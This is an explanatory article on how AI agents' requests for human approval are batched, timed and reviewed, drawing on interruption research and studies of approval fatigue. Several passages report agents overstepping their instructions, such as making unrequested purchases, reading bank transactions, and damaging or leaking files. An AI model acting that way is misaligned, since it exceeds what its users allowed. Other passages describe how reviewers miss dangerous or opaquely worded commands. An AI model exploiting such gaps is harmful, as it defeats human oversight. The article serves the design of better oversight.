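# Batching and Timing of AI Agents' Requests for Human Decisions

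## How agents come to wait for people

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an AI agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. The tools are ordinary software functions, such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email. A chatbot, by contrast, only answers in text. The agent works in a loop in which a language model reads the task and the record of earlier steps, picks a tool and reads the result, until the task is complete or something prevents it from continuing. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run this way for hours, while the person who assigned the task may be doing something else.

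An agent is autonomous to the extent that it takes steps without a person choosing each one. Usually it still has to stop and ask at some steps, either because it lacks the authority to go on or because it lacks a fact that the person never mentioned. Answering takes some of the person's attention, and a slow answer delays the work. Deciding when such a question should reach the person is a scheduling problem, and it has become a practical one now that some people run several agents at once.

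### What agents ask for

A request is any message in which an agent asks a person for a decision. The reviewer is the person who answers it.

A permission request asks the reviewer to allow one specific action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code by default asks for approval before every file write and every shell command, so users can't start a large task and walk away. The agent has chosen its next step and lacks only the authority to take it. How much authority an agent has is often unclear. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that users tend to state the result they want far more explicitly than the powers they are giving the agent. A user may be happy for an agent to gather information but still expect to make the consequential decisions.

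An agent asks a clarifying question to get information that its instructions left out, such as a preference or a specification. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a procurement manager whose agents each handle one purchase. A missing specification may be in the records of earlier orders, or it may exist only in the manager's head. Unlike when it needs permission, the agent can therefore sometimes find the answer itself, though its search may fail.

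In plan approval, a reviewer makes one decision on a whole sequence of steps before the agent carries out any of them. An agent moving a company's customer records to a new database might list nine steps and wait for approval before starting. That one answer can replace nine permission requests, but the reviewer has to judge step seven without knowing what the agent will find in steps one to six.

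Finally, the agent may ask a person to review finished work and accept it, reject it or send it back for changes. In software, this is usually a pull request, a set of proposed changes that somebody reads before they become part of the program. One developer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started an agent at 10 p.m., let it run until 5 a.m. and had three pull requests to review in the morning. Anthropic chose this customer story, so it is weak evidence of how often such runs go well. But it illustrates how the human decision can come at the end, when the agent has nothing left to do and only the people who need the result are waiting. On longer tasks, the reviewer may also look at unfinished work at planned checkpoints.

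### The life of a request

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem they study with two Codex agents that work for the same person. One is building a daily sales report and the other is programming an online checkout. The report must sort sales by business day, but the instructions do not say which time zone defines a business day.

The agent first has to notice that its instructions leave out a detail, such as which time zone to use. It could instead adopt the server's time zone and carry on, in which case it sends no request and there is nothing to schedule. If it does notice the gap, it writes and submits a question, which may set off a notification on the person's screen. The person may be writing code, sitting in a meeting or sleeping, so hours can pass before she notices the question, even if answering it takes five seconds.

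Once she notices it, she has to recall which report this is, who reads it and where those readers are. *The Decision Packet* (2026), a practitioner's account of working with agents, shows how this effort accumulates. The author's agent checked a group of websites for broken links and found several dozen. It repaired most on its own but had questions about fourteen, such as whether to redirect an old address or retire it. It asked him about these one at a time in a chat and waited for each reply before continuing. All fourteen questions were legitimate, but for each one he had to work out again which page was at issue, what the alternatives were and how the choice fitted the rest of the site.

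The person then makes the decision, and the agent resumes. She also has to return to what she was doing when the question arrived, which takes time that researchers have tried to measure. In their model, Wang and colleagues assign separate penalties for notifying the person, for the time she spends answering, and for every period in which the task remains incomplete. Separating them is useful because different interventions reduce different penalties.

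A scheduler is whatever determines when a request reaches the reviewer. It can be a program that sits between the agents and the reviewer, or a rule that the agents follow. It can do five things.

A system can suppress a request so that the reviewer never sees it. The simplest way is a standing rule, a decision made once that answers a whole class of later requests. *The Decision Packet* notes that an agent with standing authority to repair obvious broken links has no reason to ask about the next one. Software can also decide in the person's place, as Claude Code's auto mode does for permission requests. InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) says that human approval remains at selected points for sensitive operations. Auto mode is partly a response to approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what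 they approve. An agent can also withdraw a request after submitting it. If it asks which time zone to use and then finds the answer in an old report, withdrawing the question saves the person the time to answer, though the notification has already reached them.

An agent can use deferral, which means delaying a request until a moment when it disturbs the reviewer less, such as when she has just finished a piece of her own work. It can also group several requests into a package that she decides in one session, a sitting in which she answers one or more requests. The fourteen link questions would have fitted into a single session. Both methods reduce interruptions but lengthen waits.

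The system can also order the requests so that the reviewer deals with the most pressing one first. This changes which agent waits longest but doesn't reduce the number of interruptions. If a request goes unanswered for a set period, the system can time out and fall back on something else, such as a cautious default or another reviewer. A time-out limits the wait, but if the fallback is to go ahead, the agent acts without the decision it asked for.

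### What waiting costs the work

A blocking request stops the agent's work until the reviewer answers, while a non-blocking request lets the agent keep working. The same question can be either one, depending on how much work the agent can do without the answer. The sales-report agent could draw the charts and write the headings while it waits for an answer about the time zone. In Wang and colleagues' procurement example, the agent can extract the suppliers' prices and compute the full cost of each offer before it knows the longest acceptable delivery time. When this work runs out, the request becomes blocking.

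Delay cost is the loss per unit of time that a request stays unanswered. For a blocking request, it is the value of having the result sooner. For a non-blocking request, it can be close to zero at first and then jump when the agent runs out of independent work. Wang and colleagues find that an agent with plenty of other work left can still be better off asking earlier, since the answer may then arrive before the agent needs it. An early question need not interrupt the reviewer early if something holds it until the reviewer has a convenient moment.

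An agent can also guess and keep working, which loses nothing if the guess is right. But the sales-report agent might assume Greenwich time, build thirty tables and then learn that the company defines its days by Sydney time. Redoing the tables adds to the delay, which grows with every step that relied on the guess.

Whether an agent can act on a guess depends largely on whether the action is reversible, meaning that somebody can easily undo it. The agent can often take a reversible action first and have the reviewer check it later, as with an edit to a file whose earlier version is still in storage. Payments, emails to customers, and deletions of data without a backup are irreversible. An answer that arrives after such an action is too late, so the agent should wait for the answer before acting, even if it continues with other work in the meantime.

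A system that sorts requests only by whether an action is technically reversible will misclassify some of them, because reversing an action does not always undo its consequences. Mirsky and colleagues contrast two jobs for a personal assistant, moving a routine appointment and cancelling an important meeting. Anyone can put a cancelled meeting back in the calendar, but the other participants may have made different plans by then, or taken offence.

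An agent that asks at once interrupts the reviewer at a moment she did not choose, but if the question reaches her late, the work stalls or continues unchecked. Mirsky and colleagues describe the same tension for a personal assistant, which becomes useless if it asks for confirmation too often and oversteps the user's expectations if it asks too rarely.

### One reviewer, several agents

The conflict is mild when an attentive person has one agent, since she can watch it and answer as it goes. It gets worse when several agents depend on her. The best usage data so far come from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which analyses Codex records. More than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at the same time at some point each week, but the distribution is very uneven. In the week before 11 June 2026, 63.9% of users with individual accounts and 67.4% of those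 in outside organisations never had two agents working at once, and most of the others peaked at two. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7% of users never had two working at once, and 28.6% ran five or more at some point in the week.

OpenAI is not a typical employer, as Johnston and colleagues acknowledge. Its staff know the models well and face no limits on how much they use them. In these figures, supervising several agents is common among heavy users and still a minority habit elsewhere. We can only guess whether other users will follow, though the people with the most experience of agents and the freest access to them have clearly taken it up.

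*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of its own workforce, reports that by August agents in interactive sessions logged six hours for every employee hour, and it calls human attention the bottleneck for what agents produce. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), whose title quotes an employee in the study, reports that 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for human input. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* specifies that this figure is for interactive sessions, so it does not describe agents that people set up to run alone.

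The 80% figure overstates the loss. It may well include agents that have finished their work and sit in an open window until the next instruction. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, fairly objects that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A paused agent generates no text, so it costs little to keep, unlike an idle employee who still draws a salary. The company gets the result later, but sometimes nobody needs it sooner.

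The two Codex agents show why sharing a person is difficult. While the sales-report agent waits to hear about the time zone, the checkout agent asks whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both agents have paused, so whichever question the person answers first, the other agent waits longer. Neither agent can tell from its own task which order is better. The example is hypothetical, but the situation could arise for anyone with two agents open in separate windows.

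### A running example

An example with assumed round numbers illustrates the tradeoff between interrupting a person and keeping agents waiting. An engineer receives four requests an hour from several coding agents. She loses 10 minutes of concentration each time she stops to answer requests, however many she answers, and each answer takes 2 minutes. For every hour that a request waits, the delay is as bad as losing 6 minutes of her time.

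If she answers every request the moment it arrives, four sessions take 40 minutes and four answers take another 8. The agents therefore take up 48 minutes of each hour, leaving her 12 for her own work.

If she looks at the agents only once every four hours, sixteen requests pile up. The session takes 10 minutes of overhead and 32 minutes of answering, which saves her a lot of time. But if the requests arrived evenly, each has waited two hours on average, and the delay adds 16 × 2 × 6 = 192 minutes. The total is 234 minutes over four hours, or 58.5 per hour, which is worse than answering at once. With one session an hour, she spends 10 + 8 = 18 minutes, and four requests that waited half an hour on average add 12. The total of 30 minutes per hour is well below that of answering at once or every four hours.

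The result depends heavily on counting each hour a request waits as 6 minutes of the engineer's time. If each hour counted as a full 60 minutes, the hourly session would come to the equivalent of 138 minutes of her time per hour, while answering at once would still come to 48. Which schedule is better therefore depends on Hochstein's question about what an idle agent costs the business, and the answer may differ among the four requests. A question about the colour of a chart can wait until the afternoon, but a request to restart a payment server that has just failed probably can't.

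## What an interruption costs the person

In the running example, each stop takes 10 minutes of the engineer's time and each answer takes 2. These figures combine several uses of time that have different causes.

Noticing a request can break a person's concentration even if she leaves it for later. To answer it, she has to leave her own work, perhaps half-finished, recover the request's context, and then find her place again afterward. The resumption lag is the time between the end of an interruption and her first step back in the earlier task. It depends mostly on what she was doing before, so a clearer request does little to shorten it. An interruption can also cause stress and mistakes in her own work, both of which can outlast it.

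### Speed and stress

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, most of them German university students, to play a human resources manager returning from holiday to a full inbox. Each participant answered three sets of twelve emails. They completed one set without interruption. During the other two, a "supervisor" telephoned or sent an instant message about every two minutes. The supervisor's questions were about staff, like the emails, in one set and about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party, in the other. Participants had to respond immediately, and the researchers subtracted the time this took from the total.

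People finished the emails faster when they were interrupted, taking 20.3 minutes with questions on the same topic and 20.6 with unrelated ones, compared with 22.8 without interruptions. The number of errors and the politeness of the emails did not differ. But on a 20-point scale, participants rated their stress at 6.9 without interruptions, 9.5 with same-topic questions and 9.1 with unrelated ones. Frustration rose from 4.7 to about 6.5, and people also reported more effort and time pressure. Mark and colleagues suggest that people hurry to make up for the time they expect to lose.

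The finding about errors covers only slips such as typos and misspelled names, so it doesn't show whether the answers became less helpful. The emails were also about 7% shorter when the supervisor asked about the same topic. An engineer who saves time in a similar way might write fewer tests.

*Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper, reports that interruptions slowed work and had no effect on stress, whereas Mark and colleagues found faster work and more stress. The Association for Psychological Science's *Even Small Distractions Derail Productivity* describes a George Mason University study in which interruptions took up time and also lowered the quality of people's work. The effect on speed probably depends on the task, so it isn't safe to assume that interruptions will make an engineer faster. If Mark and colleagues are right about stress,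 a company that measures only output could miss much of the harm.

### Errors after a few seconds

A permission request may disrupt a person's work even when approving the command takes only two seconds. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) tested interruptions almost that short.

In one experiment, 300 students learned a repeating cycle of seven steps, one for each letter of UNRAVEL. At U, for example, the student had to decide whether a character on the screen was underlined or in italics, and at R whether it was red or yellow. The screen never showed which step came next, so the students had to remember their place. Every six steps on average, a box appeared and they typed a few characters into it. This took 200 of the students 4.4 seconds on average. The other 100 typed only two letters, which took 2.8 seconds, about as long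 as one step of the task.

Students chose the wrong first step after 5.8% of the longer interruptions, compared with an error rate of 1.8% on later steps. After the shorter interruptions, the rates were 4.3% and 2.0%. That is two to four additional errors per hundred interruptions. Once students had chosen a step, they performed it as accurately as before. They could lose their place without obvious hesitation, since they took 3.04 seconds instead of 2.73 after the longer interruptions and no longer than usual after the shorter ones. After the longer interruptions, they were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one.

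An engineer who pauses a manual database update to approve an agent's command could likewise run one of her own steps twice. But her screen, unlike the students', may show where she stopped. Altmann and colleagues point out that earlier studies, many of which used richer displays, usually found that people resumed their task more slowly after an interruption but made no more errors. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to office work. Still, a request that takes only a few seconds to answer can probably cause a mistake.

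### The way back to work

After an interruption, office workers often don't go straight back to what they were doing. For *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged 2,267 hours of ordinary computer work by 27 people at Microsoft over two weeks. They recorded each email or instant-message alert and the windows people used before and after it. If somebody opened the alerting program within 15 seconds, Iqbal and Horvitz assumed the alert was the reason.

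People responded at once to 41% of email alerts and 71% of instant messages. After opening their email, people took 9.5 minutes on average to return to any of the windows they had left, partly because they read other messages and opened other programs. Those who had responded at once took a further 16.5 minutes to properly resume the suspended work. For instant messages, the two periods were 8 and 11 minutes. After 27% of alerts, people stayed away for more than two hours from the window they had been using.

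These times measure absence from one task, and people may have spent much of that absence on other useful work. The absences that averaged 16.5 minutes had a standard deviation of more than 27 minutes, so a few very long ones account for much of that average. Still, a question that takes two minutes to answer can lead to a much longer diversion. People returned sooner to windows that stayed mostly visible than to windows covered by other windows. An agent's question in a small panel beside the engineer's work might therefore divert her for less time than one that fills the screen.

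In Gallup's interview *Too Many Interruptions at Work?*, Gloria Mark, who also led the email experiment, describes a study in which researchers followed 36 office workers for three days and timed their activities to the second. When people resumed interrupted work on the same day, they took an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds to return to it. Popular articles often claim that people need about 23 minutes to regain their focus after an interruption.

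*No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) reports a figure of 25 minutes and 26 seconds from a similar analysis of 24 workers at an outsourcing company that served financial firms. The two figures evidently come from different data, but both measure the time until a worker resumed the same piece of work. In the published study, workers turned to an average of 2.26 other pieces of work in between. If an analyst takes a call, spends ten minutes on the caller's problem, answers some email and then reopens her report, all of that time counts towards the 25 minutes, even if she needs only a few seconds to find her place.

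Workers caused about half of the interruptions themselves. They returned to their work after an average of 22 minutes and 37 seconds when the interruption came from outside, and 29 minutes when they had interrupted themselves. The overall standard deviation was almost 55 minutes, so some very long gaps raised the average.

If each interruption really cost 23 minutes of concentration, the engineer with four requests an hour would lose 92 minutes in every 60.

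### Expected cost of interruption

A single average is in any case a poor guide to whether a particular moment is a bad one. Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), presented methods for estimating the cost from a person's computer activity, calendar, and the sights and sounds around her. A program cannot observe her attention directly. It can, however, estimate how probable each state of attention is, given the evidence, and weight the cost of disturbing her accordingly:

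expected cost of interruption = Σ p(state | evidence) × cost of disturbing her in that state

The sum runs over all the states. The example below uses invented numbers and has three states, in which the engineer is concentrating, doing routine work or between tasks.

| State | Cost of an interruption | Probability over the whole day | Probability when she has been typing code steadily | Probability when she has just opened her email |
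|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrating | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Routine work | 6 min | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Between tasks | 2 min | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Expected cost | | 10.0 min | 17.0 min | 4.6 min |

Without evidence of what she is doing, the program estimates an expected loss of 10 minutes, as in the running example. The estimate rises to 17 minutes if she has been typing code steadily and falls to 4.6 if she has just opened her email. Of those 4.6 minutes, 2 come from the one-in-ten chance that she is still concentrating, so a program that underestimates this chance will make the expected loss look much smaller than it is. A scheduler can use such estimates to choose when to deliver a request.

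One way to estimate both the probabilities and the costs is to ask people. Horvitz, Koch and Apacible's *BusyBody* describes a system that occasionally asks users how interruptible they feel and builds a personal model from their answers. However, Iqbal and Horvitz found that people seemed largely unaware of how long they spent on alerts and on the diversions that followed. A model trained on what people report may therefore predict their annoyance better than it predicts the time they lose.

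### What an agent's question costs

In this example, an interruption costs the same whatever the agent asks. But some questions are hard to understand, and others the agent had no need to ask. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, assign a cost to the question itself:

attention cost of a question = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Here r is a readability score from 0 to 20 and v is the value of asking, from 0 to 10. Each question costs one unit, plus up to one unit for reading effort and up to one more for avoidability. A question with a readability of 16 and a value of 8 costs 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. A session's total cost is the sum of the costs of its questions.

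A language model assigns both scores. It gives a question a high value score only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent cannot look it up, the task requires it and the user can supply it. If an agent asks a shopper for a price that is on the product page, the question might score 18 for readability and 1 for value, and would then cost 2 units despite being easy to read.

To test the measure, Zhang and colleagues gave two annotators 60 pairs of conversations in which the agents had asked the same number of questions. Excluding ties, the annotators picked the conversation with the higher attention cost as the more tiring one in 75% of their judgements, compared with 50% expected by chance. The value score accounts for almost all of this agreement, since it matched their choices 73.6% of the time on its own. Reading effort and the number of words in the questions each matched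 only about 57% of the time. Unnecessary questions seem to tire people more than long ones, though the annotators were reading transcripts, not being interrupted at work.

An interruption budget is a fixed limit on how many optional questions an agent may ask during one task. Once the agent reaches the limit, it must continue with what it knows. Zhang and colleagues tested budgets of one to three questions with eight language models on retail, airline, telecom and shopping tasks. Another model played the customer and revealed its preferences only when asked. Without a budget, agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session.

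| Budget | Attention cost saved | Task reward kept | Benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

Task reward is the score for completing the task correctly. The third column makes budgets look better than they are, because agents that never ask questions already score about 35 points, compared with 49 for agents that can ask without limit. A budget of one question loses half of the points that asking adds. Questions beyond the third added only 1.8 points per unit of attention, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a budget suits people who would give up more than about two points to save a unit.

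Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on people's attention by only 16%. The models also differed greatly in how much they gained from asking. On telecom tasks without a budget, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points, while the company's much newer GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Giving every agent the same budget would therefore restrict some useful questions while allowing many poor ones.

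Zhang and colleagues also had the agent review each question before sending it, using a memory that held the user's earlier replies word for word and notes on what its tools had found. The agent could then send the question, replace it with a better one or drop it. The review cut attention cost by a further 13% under the same budgets and lowered the reward from 44.7 to 43.9 points. It removed 20% of the questions with a value of 4 or less, but only 5% of those with a value of 8 or more. Without the memory, it removed good and bad questions alike, and agents earned less reward for the same attention cost. Even with the memory, agents on shopping tasks sometimes mistook the options listed on a product page for the customer's own preferences and dropped questions they should have asked.

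The customers in these experiments were language models, and the results depended on how forthcoming they were. In a smaller comparison, GPT-6 Astra with a one-question budget gained 11.7 points from the memory review when customers disclosed only what it asked about, but lost 2.5 points when they followed the benchmarks' original instructions. Budgets also saved much less attention on research tasks, where the user held clues the agent needed. They cut attention cost by 15.6% and reward by 3.1 points, and agents with unlimited questions did at least as well when Zhang and colleagues weighed reward against attention.

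The budgets covered clarifying questions, suggestions and optional confirmations, but not identity checks or the confirmations required by the customer-service rules. The results therefore provide little evidence about the mandatory permission requests that coding agents send.

### From the laboratory to agents

None of these researchers measured what happens when agents interrupt people who are busy with their own work. Zhang and colleagues' simulated customers have no other work to return to, so attention cost leaves out the resumption lag. People in the office and laboratory studies did have other work, but their interruptions came from colleagues, email or the experimenters.

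The errors that Altmann and colleagues found are the most likely to carry over to agents' requests. It made no difference whether the students typed letters or digits, which suggests that turning away from the sequence was enough to cause errors. A permission request makes a person turn away in the same way. How often this causes mistakes in real work with agents is unknown.

The evidence on stress is harder to apply to agents. The supervisor's questions in the email experiment were short and factual, like an agent's clarifying questions, but they came from a person, and each set of emails took only about 20 minutes. Some of Iqbal and Horvitz's participants said they answered instant messages quickly because somebody was waiting. People may feel less obliged to an agent, or they may feel more pressure when five agents have stopped to wait for answers.

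It is also unclear whether a question disturbs the engineer less when it is about her current task. The office workers in *No Task Left Behind?* found interruptions about their current work helpful, but in the email experiment, questions about the emails were about as stressful as unrelated ones. The questions in that experiment did not help anyone answer the emails, whereas an agent might point out a problem in the file the engineer is editing.

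A second agent may also interrupt her while she is deciding on the first one's request. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* offers some reassurance, because it found that interrupting people mid-choice did not change how they gathered information or worsen the outcome overall. That finding does not show whether she scrutinises requests less carefully after answering many.

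Some reviewers may do little except answer agents. They have no work of their own to resume, so most of their effort goes into understanding each request. If the engineer were such a reviewer, she might lose 1 minute instead of 10 each time she stopped, and spend 5 minutes instead of 2 on each answer. Answering four requests an hour immediately would then take 24 minutes. Answering them in one session would take 21 minutes, but the waiting would add 12, for a total of 33, so she would do better to answer each request as it arrives.

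## How repeated requests affect the reviewer's judgement

The running example assumes that the engineer's answers are equally good from her first request of the day to her fortieth. Approval fatigue would make her scrutinise later requests less. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity called approval fatigue a core vulnerability in their responses to a consultation by NIST, the US standards agency. Microsoft argued in its response that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people.

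Fatigue is only one of several reasons people may approve requests without reading them. Sending fewer requests is the obvious remedy for fatigue, but it would not help with all of the other causes.

### Why people stop reading

Repeated requests may exhaust a reviewer's attention, because each decision takes effort. If so, a break should restore it. Repetition can also form a habit. A reviewer who has approved 200 commands without anything going wrong may click the button before she has taken in the words, and a break probably won't change that.

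Even a well-rested reviewer may miss a dangerous command because she so rarely sees one. When 999 requests in 1,000 are harmless, she has little reason to suspect the next. Screening out some of the harmless requests before they reach her might help.

Sometimes reading a command does not help, because its text doesn't show what it will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code the script contains.

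She may also decide, quite sensibly, that reading isn't worth her time:

expected benefit of reading = p × q × L

Here p is the probability that the request is dangerous, q is the probability that reading it would reveal the danger, and L is the loss if the action goes ahead. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, reading reveals half of the dangers, and a bad command takes 10 hours (600 minutes) to repair. Reading a request then saves an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × 600 = 0.3 minutes, or 18 seconds, so it is worth spending ten seconds on it but not a full minute. If the agent is working on a disposable copy of the files and a mistake takes only 10 minutes to repair, the benefit falls to 0.3 seconds.

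These explanations overlap. An opaque command lowers q, and tiredness may make each second of reading feel more burdensome. But they call for different remedies, so it matters which of them the evidence supports.

### A dangerous command in every session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

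The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, a language model that decides whether to block an action, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

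Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 95% later. The increase looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue built up during the session cannot explain the high miss rate at the start. Some testers may have brought a habit of approving from earlier work. The rarity of dangerous commands or the testers' indifference could explain the rest, but the experiment cannot separate the two.

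The testers could well have been indifferent, because they were not working on their own code. They would have lost nothing if the test environment had been destroyed, so L was close to zero. A developer whose own database is at risk may well read more carefully.

The comparison between early and late requests is also weak because Anthropic does not say that it randomised how many requests preceded the dangerous one. Testers who had already answered 50 requests may have worked fast and read little from the start. Anthropic could have ruled this out by showing the dangerous command to a random half of the testers at the fifth request and to the others at the fifty-fifth.

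Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers rejected, and a tester who rejected everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic concedes in the same post that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for a person who checks every action carefully.

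Anthropic sells the classifier as part of Claude Code and published the experiment to justify making it the default, which is a reason to want an independent replication. Still, small design choices are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The result is good evidence that people can approve obviously dangerous commands at a very high rate, but weaker evidence that the number of earlier requests causes this.

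### When bad requests are common

People did much better in an experiment reported in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the 18 actions it attempted went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions.

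The 34 participants who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven that went too far and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They spent 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds on each, so people can evidently tell the two apart even when they answer quickly. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of shell commands and had only 18 requests, more than a third of which went too far. Any of these differences might explain why they outperformed Anthropic's testers.

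The two measures are not quite equivalent either, because an action outside the user's instructions can still be welcome. Of the 34, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Yan also tested what happens when people see fewer harmless requests. A model automatically approved eight of the necessary actions for another 44 participants, leaving them ten requests to answer, seven of them for excessive actions. They blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, no better than the people who had answered all 18 requests. Participants in a group that set standing rules beforehand answered 10.9 requests on average and rejected only a third of the excessive actions they saw. Some people in that group had already blocked whole categories of actions, so those who still saw the requests may have been more permissive to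 begin with.

These results count against the assumption that a reviewer who gets fewer requests will automatically give each one more attention, although eighteen requests may be too few for their number to matter.

### Approvals in real use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, after reporting 93% in an earlier post. Such a high rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading the requests, because if ten requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99%.

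The same post reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object to some things. Fewer, larger decisions may get more scrutiny, but plans also differ from commands in other ways that could explain the rejections. Plans describe the work in ordinary language, and a user can reject one because she prefers a different design. Few users have a preference about how an agent carries out a routine command, such as listing the files in a folder.

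Many users avoid permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, as graded by a language model, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the gap may partly reflect different users and tasks. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it does not show how common harm is in sessions overall.

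Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. They counted the user's review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not give enough information for a sound decision. A report could fall into both groups. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and Codex requested permission to run a dense shell script that also checked that the file existed and searched it afterwards.

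Zhong and colleagues explain that users who turn off requests accept the risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests per session. This seems more like a deliberate choice than exhaustion. We cannot tell from public reports how often reviewers fail, because nobody writes a report when a careful user rejects a command.

Software practitioners give a similar account of their own behaviour. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 of them and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that using an agent defeats the purpose if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

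People said their attention varied between requests. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Some interviewees paid less attention when the agent was confined to a protected environment. This is consistent with people reading more carefully when they have more to lose. That approach works if dangerous requests look dangerous, but it fails with a command like `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine and can run harmful code.

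These are self-reports, and people may overestimate how careful they are. Salerno and colleagues also conclude that if somebody approves the same kind of request 50 times because she is tired or in a hurry, a system that learns from past answers should not infer that she wants such requests approved automatically.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

If scrutiny does fall as requests accumulate, asking a person about everything can let more danger through than asking her about less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, puts this in a simple model. A reviewer's reliability r is the probability that she catches a dangerous action when it reaches her:

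r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled, C is her capacity, s is the drop in reliability with each request beyond that capacity, and r_min is her minimum reliability. Turan sets s at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, she catches every dangerous action in her first 25 requests. By the 45th request she has a 60% chance of catching one, and from the 65th onwards she has a 20% chance.

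Suppose the engineer's agents take 100 actions in a day, and ten of them, spread evenly, are dangerous. A filter scores the risk of each action, sends the riskiest to her and lets the others proceed. The figures for the filter's performance in this table are invented, while those for her reliability follow Turan's formula with a capacity of 25.

| Actions sent to her | Dangerous ones among them | Her average reliability | Dangerous actions she misses | Dangerous actions the filter misses | Total let through |
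|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 56% | 4.4 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 40 | 9 | 94% | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 100% | 0 | 5 | 5.0 |

Sending her everything lets through almost three times as many dangerous actions as sending her 40. Sending only ten is even worse, because the filter then misses half of the dangerous ones. If she is sent 40, the filter could miss four of the ten dangerous actions and the total let through would still be slightly below the 4.4 that get through when she reviews everything. If it missed five, reviewing everything would be better.

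Turan simulated the same tradeoff with 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw every action. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72% and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39%.

Only the filter's side of the model is based on measurements. A language model scored each action's risk, and Turan compared the scores with his own labels, which marked 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or a block. Those labels are debatable, because when he had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Everything about the human reviewer is assumed, including her capacity, the rate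 of decline, the floor and her perfect reliability at the start. The formula also leaves out any recovery during breaks. Turan acknowledges that the central result follows from the assumed decline and calls for a study with real people.

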